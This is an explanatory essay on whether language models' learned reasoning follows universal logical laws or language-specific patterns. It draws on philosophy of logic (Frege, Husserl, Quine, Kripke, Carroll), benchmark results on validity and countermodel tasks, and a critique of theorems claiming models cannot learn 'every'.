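# Whether language models' learned reasoning follows universal logical rules or the patterns of particular languages

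## What it would mean for a language model to follow a logical rule

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce more text. People also use these models to draw conclusions, such as whether a contract clause applies, a proof works, or an alibi rules out a suspect. Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises, and most logicians think its laws are the same for speakers of Chinese and English. But a model learns from text in particular languages, and from far more text in some than in others. Its reasoning might therefore follow either logical rules or patterns in that text.

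### Validity and logical form

An argument, in the logician's sense, is a set of premises together with a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion is true in every possible case in which the premises are all true. A case with true premises and a false conclusion is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes an argument invalid. Consider:

- If it rained, the ground is wet. It rained. So the ground is wet.
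- If it rained, the ground is wet. The ground is wet. So it rained.

The argument that concludes the ground is wet has no counterexample. Logicians call its pattern, "if P then Q; P; so Q", modus ponens. The argument that concludes it rained has a counterexample, because someone may have hosed the ground on a dry day. Its pattern, "if P then Q; Q; so P", is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The consequent is the "then" part of the sentence, and the antecedent is the "if" part.

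An argument's logical form is what remains when letters replace its subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the usual modern view that a conclusion must follow both necessarily and because of the argument's form. The second requirement is stricter. "Priya is an ophthalmologist, so Priya is an eye doctor" meets only the first, because the conclusion depends on what the two nouns mean and no longer follows if "acrobat" replaces "eye doctor". The example adapts one from the introductory textbook *forall x* (Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2021), which also shows that a valid argument can have a false conclusion: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; so oranges are musical instruments.

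Whether an argument containing "if" has a counterexample depends on when an "if" sentence is true. Classical logic uses the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false:

| Example | P (it rained) | Q (the ground is wet) | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain soaked the ground | true | true | true |
| It rained, but a cover kept the ground dry | true | false | false |
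| Someone hosed the ground on a dry day | false | true | true |
| A dry day and no hose | false | false | true |

Each row is one possible case, so we can also use the table to test whether a rule is valid. The premises of modus ponens, "if P then Q" and P, are both true only in the top row, and Q is true there as well. The premises of affirming the consequent, "if P then Q" and Q, are both true in the top row and in the row where P is false and Q is true. The conclusion, P, is false in that second row, which is the garden hose case.

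Newcomers often find the rows with a false P odd. Magnus and colleagues defend them with an example about shapes drawn on a sheet. Suppose the only grey shape on the sheet is a circle. Then "if any shape is grey, it is circular" is true, so it must be true of each shape on the sheet, including those that are not grey. Magnus and colleagues concede that many English conditionals do not fit the table, especially those about what would have happened. The row with P false and Q true matters most here. Many people hear "if" as "if and only if", a habit that linguists call conditional perfection. On that reading the sentence is false in this row, so the row is no longer a counterexample to affirming the consequent, and the inference becomes valid.

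Arguments that turn on "all", "some" and "no" are syllogisms, and they need a different kind of case: a small imaginary world. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, a set of test problems for language models, write some of their problems in Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, so that knowledge of the world cannot help. In that vocabulary, a valid and an invalid syllogism look like this:

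- All raths are uffish. Zindle is a rath. So Zindle is uffish.
- All raths are uffish. Zindle is uffish. So Zindle is a rath.

We can refute the argument that Zindle is a rath by imagining a world with only two things in it, 0 and 1. Both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and Zindle is 1. Logicians call this world a countermodel because both premises are true in it and the conclusion is false.

### How developers train a language model

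Developers do not build logical rules into a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes a model as a network of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths when the model's output is wrong.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this method, still calls it the standard objective. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is about 0.11 if p was 0.9 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. Suppose the passage runs "If it rained, the ground is wet. It rained. So the ground is". Applying modus ponens would help to predict "wet", but so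 would repeating the word that followed "the ground is" a few words earlier. The training does not distinguish between these methods, because both lower the penalty by raising p.

Post-training refines the pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards" uses a program to compare the output with a reference answer. Developers also train many current models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

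Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of building a fully open family of models in *Olmo 3*. They pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. These 100 billion tokens already included worked reasoning. They used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle. To make the version that reasons at length, they fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, tuned on contrasting pairs of answers, and finished with reinforcement learning.

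### Why right answers do not reveal the method

Pre-training scores a model on its next-token predictions, and training with verifiable rewards scores it on its answers. Neither scores how the model reached them, so a model can do well by using a shortcut, a statistical feature of a problem that correlates with the right answer but is not the reason that answer is right.

A training set might contain only modus ponens and affirming the consequent, with every conditional written in the order "if P, then Q". The conclusion would then repeat the second half of the conditional in every valid argument and the first half in every invalid one. A model could score 100 per cent by accepting an argument whenever its conclusion repeats the second half of a conditional. It would get the same score on an in-distribution test, whose problems come from the same process as the training problems, because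 the pattern would still hold. An out-of-distribution test uses problems generated differently, such as longer ones or ones with new content, and only this kind of test can distinguish the position shortcut from the logical rule.

This distinction is hard to apply to commercial models, and to many models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training text. Ettinger and colleagues point out that research on reinforcement learning mostly starts from models with undisclosed training data, which may include the test questions. They note that a spurious reward can then raise scores as effectively as a true one.

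Rabern and colleagues tested the skills that a logic student would use to judge whether an argument is valid. In mid-2025 they gave nine models premises with six candidate conclusions and asked which must follow. GPT-4o was right 87 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96 per cent. On a separate task, building a countermodel for an invalid argument, the same two models scored 10 and 13 per cent. The researchers take the gap as a sign of reliance on surface patterns. It may have another explanation, since a person can apply modus ponens faultlessly and still be bad at inventing two-object worlds in a prescribed format. The gap was also much smaller for Qwen3-32B, which scored 97 per cent on validity and 89 per cent on countermodels. Its chains of thought were on average seven and a half times as long as the other models'. Nonsense words made almost no difference to the validity scores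 (82.8 per cent on average, against 81.1 in ordinary English), so if the models did rely on patterns, those patterns probably didn't depend on knowledge of the subject matter.

Their training experiment provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a small model on 200,000 examples of translating sentences into logical notation and building countermodels. Its scores on those skills rose by 84 and 26 points, but its score on judging validity fell by about six. That model, at least, does not seem to judge validity by searching for counterexamples. It is still unclear how it does so, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

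Some philosophers doubt that any finite set of answers could settle which rule someone is following. A more modest, practical question is whether a model's answers still match those the rule would give when the problem changes.

### One argument through four changes

A rule about logical form depends only on that form, so a model that follows one should reach the same verdict when the language, wording, subject matter or length of the problem changes. Affirming the consequent is a good test case because both people and models tend to mistake it for a valid inference.

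| Change | The argument |
|---|---|
| None | If it rained, the ground is wet. The ground is wet. So it rained. |
| Language | 如果下过雨，地就是湿的。地是湿的。所以下过雨。 |
| Wording | The ground is wet if it rained. The ground is wet. So it rained. |
| Subject matter | If whales are mammals, whales breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. |
| Length | If a storm came in, it rained. If it rained, the ground is wet. The ground is wet. So it rained. |

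In the Chinese version, 如果 (*rúguǒ*) means "if", 就 (*jiù*) means roughly "then", and 所以 (*suǒyǐ*) means "so". The original, the Chinese and the reworded version are three wordings, or surface realizations, of one logical form. The whale argument also has this form, but everything in it is true, which makes it easy to mistake for a good argument. Psychologists call the influence of a believable conclusion a content effect. The lengthened version has a new form because it contains one more premise, but the garden hose is still a counterexample, and a model that has the rule should be able to work that out.

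All five arguments are invalid, so a model that answers "invalid" to everything would pass. Each argument therefore needs a valid counterpart that uses modus ponens instead of the fallacy, and the model has to accept those too.

A reasoner that follows a logical rule can still make occasional mistakes in applying it, and longer problems give it more chances to do so. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of twenty steps will be entirely correct only about 67 per cent of the time. A gradual decline in accuracy as problems get longer is therefore compatible with rule-following, but a sudden collapse just past the longest problems in the training data is much harder to reconcile with it.

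### Four hypotheses

Suppose a model gets the original argument right. At least four accounts of its reasoning are in play.

**(a) An invariant rule.** The model extracts the logical form from the sentences, whatever their language, and applies one procedure to it.

**(b) Patterns tied to one language.** The model has learned how English arguments with "if" and "so" tend to continue. It may have learned similar patterns for Chinese, but separately, and only as well as its Chinese training text allowed.

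**(c) A shortcut that works in every language.** The position shortcut is an example. It correctly rejects the argument in both English and Chinese, because both sentences put the condition first. It also rejects the whale argument. But it wrongly accepts the reworded version, where "it rained" is in the second half of the conditional, and the lengthened version, where "it rained" is the second half of the sentence about the storm. A shortcut that accepted any true conclusion would also give the same verdicts after translation, but it would get the whale argument wrong.

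**(d) A sound rule hidden by misreading.** The model reasons correctly from a premise it has misunderstood. If it treats 如果 as "if and only if" but English "if" as plain "if", it will accept the argument in Chinese and reject it in English, reasoning validly both times. A researcher can detect this by spelling the premise out ("the ground may also be wet for other reasons") and checking whether the error goes away.

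| | Language | Wording | Subject matter | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invariant rule | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict, with a gradual rise in slips |
| (b) One-language patterns | Worse where training text was scarce | Worse on rare phrasings | Worse on unfamiliar topics | Worse beyond familiar lengths |
| (c) Shared shortcut | Same verdict | Changes if the feature depends on wording | Changes if the feature depends on topic | Changes if the added text disturbs the feature |
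| (d) Misreading | Changes where a translation invites another reading | Changes, until the premise is spelled out | Same, unless the topic suggests another reading | Errors follow the hard sentences, not the number of steps |

The predictions overlap most in the column for language, so comparing languages is a weaker test of whether a rule is universal than it seems. A model that follows an invariant rule must judge the rain argument the same way in English and Chinese, because it converts both versions to one form and applies one procedure. But a model's judgments could also agree because it uses the same shortcut in both languages, or because it learned separate patterns from training text that was rich enough in each. If its judgments differ, the model may have interpreted the sentences differently but applied the same inference rule.

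A model that uses the position shortcut will accept the lengthened argument in English, and also in Chinese if the clauses are in the same order. Both answers are wrong, so agreement between languages doesn't show that the model follows the logical rule. A more informative test changes something else along with the language, or controls which language the model learned the skill in.

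## Philosophical arguments that logic needs universal laws

One argument, if it worked, would make such tests unnecessary. According to this argument, the laws of logic are necessary and hold for every thinker. A language model learns from text, which records only how certain people happened to write. Those people could have written differently, so the regularities in their text are not necessary, and whatever a model learns from them cannot be logic.

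Philosophers had most of this argument long before language models existed. Between about 1890 and 1914, mainly in German, they argued over psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are laws of psychology. The case for it is that logic deals with judgments and inferences, which are mental events, and psychology is the science of mental events. John Stuart Mill was a key inspiration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007). In 1843 Mill called the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, a generalisation from experience. He thought we observe that believing something excludes disbelieving it.

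### Frege on truth and what people take to be true

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who founded modern logic, attacked psychologism in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He began by distinguishing laws that describe what happens, such as those of physics, from laws that prescribe what ought to happen, such as moral laws. He argued that any true description can be turned into a prescription, because we ought to think in accordance with what is true. Frege accepted that the laws of logic prescribe how people should think, and he asked which descriptive laws these prescriptions are based on.

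Suppose that everyone in some country affirms the consequent. Whenever they believe that rain makes the ground wet, and see wet ground, they conclude that it rained. A psychologist could record this pattern as a law, which Frege would call a law of taking-to-be-true. If somebody hoses the ground on a dry day, the law correctly predicts that people who see the wet ground will conclude that it rained, but their conclusion is false. A law of truth instead concerns whether the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. In a passage that Löwenstein quotes in *Gesetze des Denkens?* (2019) ("Laws of Thought?"), Frege wrote that advice based on laws of taking-to-be-true could only help people stay in line with the average.

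Frege's main opponent, Benno Erdmann, held that logical laws are necessary only for human beings as we know them. Frege asked him to imagine beings who act on laws of thought that contradict ours. Erdmann could say only that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege wanted to know who was right, and said he would regard the beings as suffering from a new kind of madness.

*The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011), a textbook supplement from Broadview Press, recommends first asking whether there could be beings who think against the laws of logic. Conant's *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* shows that Frege's writings contain two views of logic that bear on this question. Sometimes Frege follows Immanuel Kant and treats the laws of logic as conditions for thinking at all. A being that broke them throughout would then have no thoughts, so it would not disagree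 with us. Elsewhere he treats logic as the most general science, with laws about everything, as physics has laws about matter. The beings would then hold false beliefs. The German article *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends this second view, that anyone who thought against the basic laws would be in error. Hilary Putnam, whose late work Conant explains, preferred the Kantian view. He thought we cannot understand the denial of a logical law well enough even to ask whether it is true.

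Frege held that we can justify some logical laws by deriving them from others, but he conceded that we cannot justify the most basic laws this way. He added that someone who says human nature forces us to accept these basic laws is explaining what causes us to accept them, which does not justify them.

### Husserl's argument from exactness

Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900) had far more readers at the time. He argued that if psychologism were true, logical laws would be as vague as psychological ones, they would be merely probable because we would know them only by generalising from experience, and they would be about mental events. He rejected all three consequences. Modus ponens, for example, has no "usually" in it, nobody establishes it by surveying reasoners, and it doesn't mention anyone's beliefs.

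Seron, in *The ideality of logic*, sets out the argument from exactness roughly as follows:

1. Every logical law is exact, meaning that it has no exceptions.
2. No psychological law is exact.
3. An exact law cannot follow from an inexact one.
4. So logical laws do not follow from psychological laws.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Moritz Schlick rejected the second in 1910. He argued that if logical laws are exact and are also laws of thinking, then some laws of thinking are exact, and Husserl had no right to assume otherwise. Seron accepts this objection and adds that Franz Brentano and many of his followers already believed in exact psychological laws, for example that nobody can accept and reject the same idea at the same time. Husserl's remark about subject matter is harder to refute. Schlick replied that logical sentences exist only as abstractions from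 acts of judging, but a sentence can depend on someone's thinking it without being about thinking.

Husserl also argued that if the rules of the syllogism described how people think, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch philosopher and psychologist, replied in 1905 that people who commit fallacies apply the right rules to premises they have misunderstood. This is the same idea as the misreading hypothesis about language models. Heymans is often right about conditionals, since many people hear "if" as "if and only if". But his explanation is very hard to disprove, because to show that somebody reasoned badly from a premise, we need evidence of how they understood it other than the conclusion they drew.

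Löwenstein thinks the whole attack on psychologism depends on one premise, that logical laws hold necessarily. Frege and Husserl supported this premise by placing those laws in a realm of ideal objects, neither physical nor mental. They then have to explain how a human mind can access that realm, because a rule can guide us only if we can recognise it. Frege called this access "grasping", but the term does not explain how it happens.

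### Would universal agreement be enough?

Jeffry Pelletier, Renée Elio and Philip Hanson argued in 2008 that even if psychologists discovered that all people reason by the same patterns, whatever language they speak, this would not explain why anyone ought to reason that way. Melis (2021), in *The normativity of logic in a psychologistic framework*, quotes their slogan, "Universality is not normativity". A complete description of how everyone reasons would not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

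Melis thinks a defender of psychologism can answer them, and his first answer starts from Nelson Goodman. In 1954 Goodman argued that we justify rules of deduction by adjusting rules and particular inferences to each other. We drop a rule if it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. In 1981 L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a theory of human rationality, in which the norms of reasoning are a tidied-up version of people's intuitions. He borrowed from linguistics the distinction between competence, what people are able to do under ideal conditions, and performance, what they actually do. Cohen argued that because the norms come from human competence, no experiment could show that competence to be faulty. He attributed every error to performance or to a badly designed experiment.

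This result may be too convenient. People who affirm the consequent find their inference intuitively sound. Goodman's procedure lets them correct it, because eventually one of them will hose a yard, hear the neighbours conclude from the wet ground that it rained, and reject the conclusion. But they reject it because it did not rain, which supports Frege's view that the laws of logic depend on truth rather than on what people accept.

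Drawing on Diego Marconi, Melis also answers that logic is a tool for communication, that a community needs a common standard to communicate, and that pressure to conform turns a widespread habit into a norm. This explains why we should all drive on the same side of the road better than it explains why one inference leads people into false beliefs and another does not. If fifty language models in fifty languages all affirmed the consequent, reading "if" as the material conditional, their agreement would not make the inference valid.

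### Does logic copy grammar?

The French linguist Émile Benveniste made a different argument against universality in a 1958 essay. Aristotle had listed ten categories, the basic kinds of thing one can say about a subject, such as its substance, quantity or place. Benveniste argued that this list is an inventory of Greek grammar. The category of "having", for instance, had puzzled scholars because Aristotle's examples are "is shod" and "is armed". Benveniste pointed out that in Greek these are perfect forms of the verb, which express a state resulting from an action. He also compared Greek with Ewe, a language of Togo and Ghana that uses five verbs where Greek uses "to be". He suggested that a philosopher who spoke Ewe would not have arrived at the Greek notion of "being".

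Around 1940, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf attacked what he called natural logic, the belief that thought obeys the same laws in everybody and that languages merely express it. He argued that the Greeks took the two-part sentence of their language, with its noun and verb, and made it a law of reason. He gave examples from Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, in which a single word built from a root can express what takes a subject and a predicate in English.

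Both men may be right about Aristotle without being right about validity. Categories determine how a speaker divides up a situation, and so which premises come naturally. Whether a conclusion is true whenever its premises are is a separate question. Frege dropped the distinction between subject and predicate in 1879, noting that "the Greeks defeated the Persians" and "the Persians were defeated by the Greeks" have different subjects but exactly the same conclusions follow from them. That distinction had shaped logic for two thousand years, yet he could discard it and keep the valid inferences. Benveniste ended by denying that any type of language can by itself help or hinder the activity of the mind. Experiments are needed to find out whether speakers of different languages reason differently.

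### Quine on revision and translation

W. V. Quine argued that experience could lead us to revise any statement. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we must change some of them, but we can choose which, and the laws of logic are among the candidates. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

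If Quine is right, the premise that logical laws are necessary is false. Löwenstein replies that nobody can revise beliefs for a reason without already relying on some logic. We change our beliefs because they conflict, and to see that two beliefs conflict we need a principle that rules out holding both. He calls this a transcendental argument because it starts from something we undeniably do, criticising each other's beliefs, and works back to what makes it possible. The argument is persuasive for a small core of logic, perhaps the principle that not every statement is both true and false, which Putnam at one time held to be beyond revision, but it does not obviously extend to the law of excluded middle.

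Another of Quine's arguments weakens the case for universality. A translator among the people who affirm the consequent might first render one of their words as "if". She can then report that they commit a fallacy every day, or she can decide that the word means "if and only if" and that they reason perfectly. Quine thought a good translator would nearly always conclude that she had mistranslated the word. He also blamed mistranslation for travellers' reports of tribes who accepted contradictions. On this view, we never find Frege's strange beings, but only because we impose our logic on everyone we interpret. Their absence is therefore poor evidence that logic is universal.

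Anyone who tests a language model faces the same choice. A charitable interpreter can reinterpret any consistent error as correct reasoning from an unusual premise, so it helps to state the premise explicitly and commit in advance to what the wording means.

### Carnap and the logical pluralists

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought it a mistake to look for the one true logic. His principle of tolerance, from *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), allows anyone to build their own logic if they state its rules clearly. On his view, we choose a logic for its usefulness, as we would a tool. But Carnap used "language" to mean a formal system with explicit rules, so he was not suggesting that Chinese and English speakers have different logics.

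More recent pluralists start from the definition of validity. In *Logical Pluralism* (2006), JC Beall and Greg Restall accept that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. But they point out that "case" has more than one reasonable meaning. In classical logic, a case makes every statement either true or false, never both. In intuitionistic logic, a case is a stage in constructing a proof, which may leave a statement undecided. In relevant logic, it is a situation, which may leave statements undecided and may also be inconsistent.

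| Argument | Classical | Intuitionistic | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P then Q; P; so Q | valid | valid | valid |
| If P then Q; Q; so P | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| P; so Q or not Q | valid | invalid | invalid |
| P and not P; so Q | valid | valid | invalid |

The first row needs a qualification because each logic has its own conditional. Relevant logicians reject modus ponens for the material conditional. The material conditional "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So in an inconsistent situation where P is both true and false, P and "if P then Q" are both true even if Q is not.

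Graham Priest has objected that pluralism fails as soon as we need to decide what to believe. Suppose P is true and someone asks whether to accept "Q or not Q". If the actual world is a classical case, the sentence is true, and it is hard to see why the intuitionist's verdict should stop us from accepting it. Even if pluralism survives this objection, it makes validity relative to a kind of case, and speakers who use the same kind of case get the same verdicts whatever their language. Anyone testing a model therefore needs to say which logic decides the right answers, although the choice makes no difference for affirming the consequent.

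Quine had raised a different objection in 1936 to the idea that logic rests on convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, he argued, so nobody can adopt them one at a time. The conventions have to be general, and we have to infer particular truths from them. We would therefore need logic to apply the conventions that were supposed to give us logic. Quine took the point from Lewis Carroll.

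### Why a rule cannot be one more premise

In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Carroll has the Tortoise accept the premises of a valid argument and decline to accept its conclusion. With the rain example it goes like this:

- (A) If it rained, the ground is wet.
- (B) It rained.
- (Z) The ground is wet.

The Tortoise grants A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise grants that as well, and Achilles keeps adding statements without getting him to accept Z.

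Achilles goes wrong when he writes down C, because this turns modus ponens into a premise. Modus ponens is a way of moving from premises to a conclusion, and somebody still has to make that move after the premise is added. Logicians keep rules of inference separate from axioms in their formal systems, since nothing new follows from axioms alone. Conant notes that Frege wrote out his rules of inference in ordinary prose because he thought they could not be expressed in the notation whose use depended on them.

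A language model that can recite modus ponens, or that has the rule in its prompt, may therefore still be unable to apply it. A model may also apply the rule without storing any sentence that states it, so failing to find such a sentence in the network is no evidence that the network does not use the rule.

### Plus or quus

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that we cannot tell from what a reasoner does which rule it is following. He presented this as an argument that had struck him in reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, and he did not quite endorse it.

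Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you should say 5 to be faithful to your past usage, because by "+" you have always meant quus, a function that gives 5 here but matches addition on every sum you have done before. You might answer that you learned a method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can ask whether by "count" you meant something that changes once a heap is large enough.

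You might also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, whereas addition covers all numbers. He also replied that people are disposed to make mistakes. If a boy regularly forgets to carry, we say that he adds badly, not that he correctly computes some other function. The rule determines what he ought to answer, even when he is disposed to answer something else. This is another form of Frege's distinction between what is true and what people take to be true.

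A model's correct answers to a finite set of logic problems don't determine which rule it follows. Suppose a model has seen valid chains of up to five conditionals and has judged them all correctly. It may accept valid chains of any length, or it may accept them only up to five conditionals. Twenty new problems, each judged "valid" or "invalid", allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of verdicts, and for every pattern there is a rule that produces it and fits all the old answers. A test with six conditionals would eliminate the rule that changes after five, but not one that changes after six.

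That much is an ordinary problem of induction, and more tests reduce it. Kripke's problem would remain even if we knew every answer the model would ever give, because we would still have to say which answers were mistakes. Examining the model's mechanism helps with the ordinary problem, since a rule with a cut-off is an unlikely description of a mechanism if no part of it responds to length. But Kripke pointed out that a real machine can jam or overheat, and that to call this a malfunction we must already know what the machine was supposed to compute. He thought we get this from the designer's intentions. Those intentions are a less clear guide for a language model, because its developers specify a penalty for bad predictions but do not write the resulting procedure.

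The most common reply to Kripke comes from David Lewis, who held that some properties are more natural than others, which makes plus a better candidate than quus for what you meant. Kripke himself suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we count someone as adding when their answers agree with the community's often enough. Neither the puzzle nor these replies give people an advantage over machines in principle. If the puzzle shows that no finite record of behaviour can establish that a model follows modus ponens, it shows the same for a person.

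### From necessary laws to trained systems

A pocket calculator displays 125 when someone enters 68 + 57. We can ask three separate questions: what makes it true that the sum is 125, what justifies us in believing it, and what causes the display to show 125. Frege would say that facts about numbers make it true, while Carnap would say that the rules of a language do. A proof would justify the belief, as would several people checking the working. The calculator's circuits cause the display to show 125, and they give the right answer to a sum that is necessarily true, even though an engineer could have wired them differently.

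The argument against text-trained systems treats these questions as one. It moves from what makes logical laws true, or what could justify them, to a claim about what a certain causal process can produce. To be valid, it needs the further premise that a process that could have gone differently cannot produce a system that conforms to a necessary law. The calculator is a counterexample to that premise, and so is every child who learned to reason while hearing a limited number of sentences in one language. Husserl's principle that nothing exact follows from anything inexact does not support the premise, because it concerns deriving one law from another, not building or training a reasoner.

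Frege, a leading opponent of psychologism, granted Mill that we may need experience to learn mathematics, and denied only that experience justifies it. Husserl, another leading opponent, accepted that logical concepts have a psychological origin. Someone can accept everything they said about logical laws and still think that a language model reasons logically.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a closely related mistake the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they argue that because developers pretrain models to predict tokens, models only predict tokens and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner object that later training optimises models for other things, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

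A better version of the argument gives up the claim about conformity. Löwenstein insists that a norm guides us only if we follow it because we recognise it, not if we merely happen to comply. Paul Boghossian made this a condition on inference in 2014, requiring reasoners to take their premises to support their conclusion. The calculator fails this condition, and a language model may too. Millière and Buckner note that on such accounts, whether models reason depends largely on whether they have beliefs at all, which is controversial, and they call the case for reasoning in this sense somewhat tenuous. But if "taking" the premises to support the conclusion means believing that if they are true then so is the conclusion, that belief is Carroll's C, and the reasoner still has to get from it to Z. Many philosophers also reject such accounts because they exclude animals and most unconscious human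 reasoning.

Less demanding accounts look at how a system gets from one state to the next. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from those that work the same way whatever the content, such as modus ponens. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require the states to have parts arranged like the words in a sentence, and the rule to preserve truth. In earlier work, Buckner requires less and would count flexible judgments based on similarity, of the kind that animals without language may make.

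On these accounts the question is empirical, and Millière and Buckner find the results mixed. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to trace the values of variables through short programs. It relied on shallow heuristics early in training but later developed a general mechanism that worked whatever the variables and values were. This is good evidence that statistical training can produce a content-independent procedure, though the network was small and the task formal. For models trained on ordinary text, Millière and Buckner cite signs of a general circuit for syllogisms, which the model's knowledge of the world can override. Their sceptical opponents now mostly make an empirical claim too, that models do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail on others.

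In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch is more optimistic, arguing that language models learn by what he calls variational induction. Scientists have long used this method in experiments, changing one circumstance while keeping the others fixed to see whether the result changes. A large body of text provides similar variation. The topic of a conditional argument changes across passages while the conclusion still follows, so the topic makes no difference, but if the second premise and the conclusion are swapped, the new conclusion doesn't follow. Pietsch claims that with enough variation, training can separate necessary relationships from spurious ones.

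Much depends on what counts as "enough" variation. If every conditional in the text had its "if" clause first, no amount of variation in topic would separate the logical rule from a shortcut based on position. Pietsch also describes the result of training as a vast collection of probabilistic laws. Husserl would not have accepted these as laws of logic, but they do not need to be, because they describe how the model produces its output and do not justify any inference. However, Pietsch's account does not guarantee that together they amount to modus ponens rather than to a good imitation that fails on unusual problems. Whether they do depends partly on how much a text corpus can reveal about the meaning of words such as "every", a question on which there are formal proofs.

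## Theorems on what logic can be learned from text

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that no language model can learn what "every" means, however large it is and however much text it processes. They extend the result to "always", "never", "necessarily" and "if … then". If they are right, a model cannot learn what validity is either, because the definition of validity refers to every case in which the premises are true.

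### The proof about "every"

Asher and colleagues write each possible world as a string of short sentences. A world with three objects might be written "a1 is blue, a2 is blue, a3 is not blue". The model has to learn which strings are consistent with "every object is blue". Of the 2ⁿ strings describing n objects, only one is consistent.

h(n) is the hypothesis that sorts strings of length n correctly, and h(∞) is the one that sorts infinitely long strings correctly. Asher and colleagues require a model to learn h(∞) because "every" applies to domains of any size. A model that treated "every" as "each of the first twenty" would classify "every object is blue, but object 21 is not" as consistent.

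They define learning in terms of probabilities. Before training, the model spreads its probability as evenly as possible, which they call a maximum-entropy prior. It has effectively learned a hypothesis if, after a finite amount of training, there is a threshold α such that all the strings that fit the hypothesis, and no others, have risen from below α to above it. The probability in question is that of the string, given the hypothesis. Four propositions follow, which in outline are:

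1. A model that multiplies the probabilities of successive words to get the probability of a text has a "non-degenerate" distribution, meaning that a string's probability drops below any given level once the string is long enough.
2. If a model can learn h(n) for arbitrarily large n, it can learn h(∞). An infinite string that is not all blue has a non-blue object at some finite position, and the model would have ruled it out there.
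3. A model with a non-degenerate distribution cannot learn h(∞), because whatever α is, a long enough all-blue string has a probability below it.
4. A model with a maximum-entropy prior that learns by updating on evidence cannot learn h(∞) either, because what it learns about strings of length n does not favour any hypothesis about longer ones.

Together these imply that every model fails at some finite length. This corollary matters most in practice, because no model is ever given an infinite world. Asher and colleagues also think it takes their result beyond David Hume's problem of induction, that past cases never guarantee future ones.

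### Improbable strings and confident verdicts

Suppose a model is told that every object is blue, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to "blue" for each new object. The all-blue string has a probability of 0.90 for 10 objects, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. Its probability falls only because the 1 per cent chance of "not blue" accumulates with each object. At every length, the all-blue string is still at least 99 times as probable as any other string, yet by the reasoning of Proposition 3 the model is failing.

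We could get the model's verdict by adding the question "Is every object blue?" after the text and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. These can add up to almost 1 however improbable the text was, because the model computes them given that text. Similarly, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but anyone who looks through the pack can tell whether it contains a joker. Asher and colleagues mention both the probability that a string fits the hypothesis and the probability of the string given the hypothesis, but their definition of learning uses only the probability of the string.

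The model with 0.99 is also a counterexample to Proposition 2 if the threshold can vary with length. At each finite length some threshold separates the all-blue string from the rest, so the model learns h(n) for every n. The infinite all-blue string has probability zero, so the model doesn't learn h(∞). The proposition would hold if we required one threshold for all lengths, but then a model would count as understanding "every" only if it assigned long texts about the same probability as short ones.

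Proposition 1 has a smaller gap. According to its proof, a string's probability decreases with each added word, but a decreasing probability can level off above zero. If the chance of "not blue" were 1/4 for the first object, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of the all-blue string would always stay above 1/2. Real networks probably can't become confident that quickly, so this gap may matter less.

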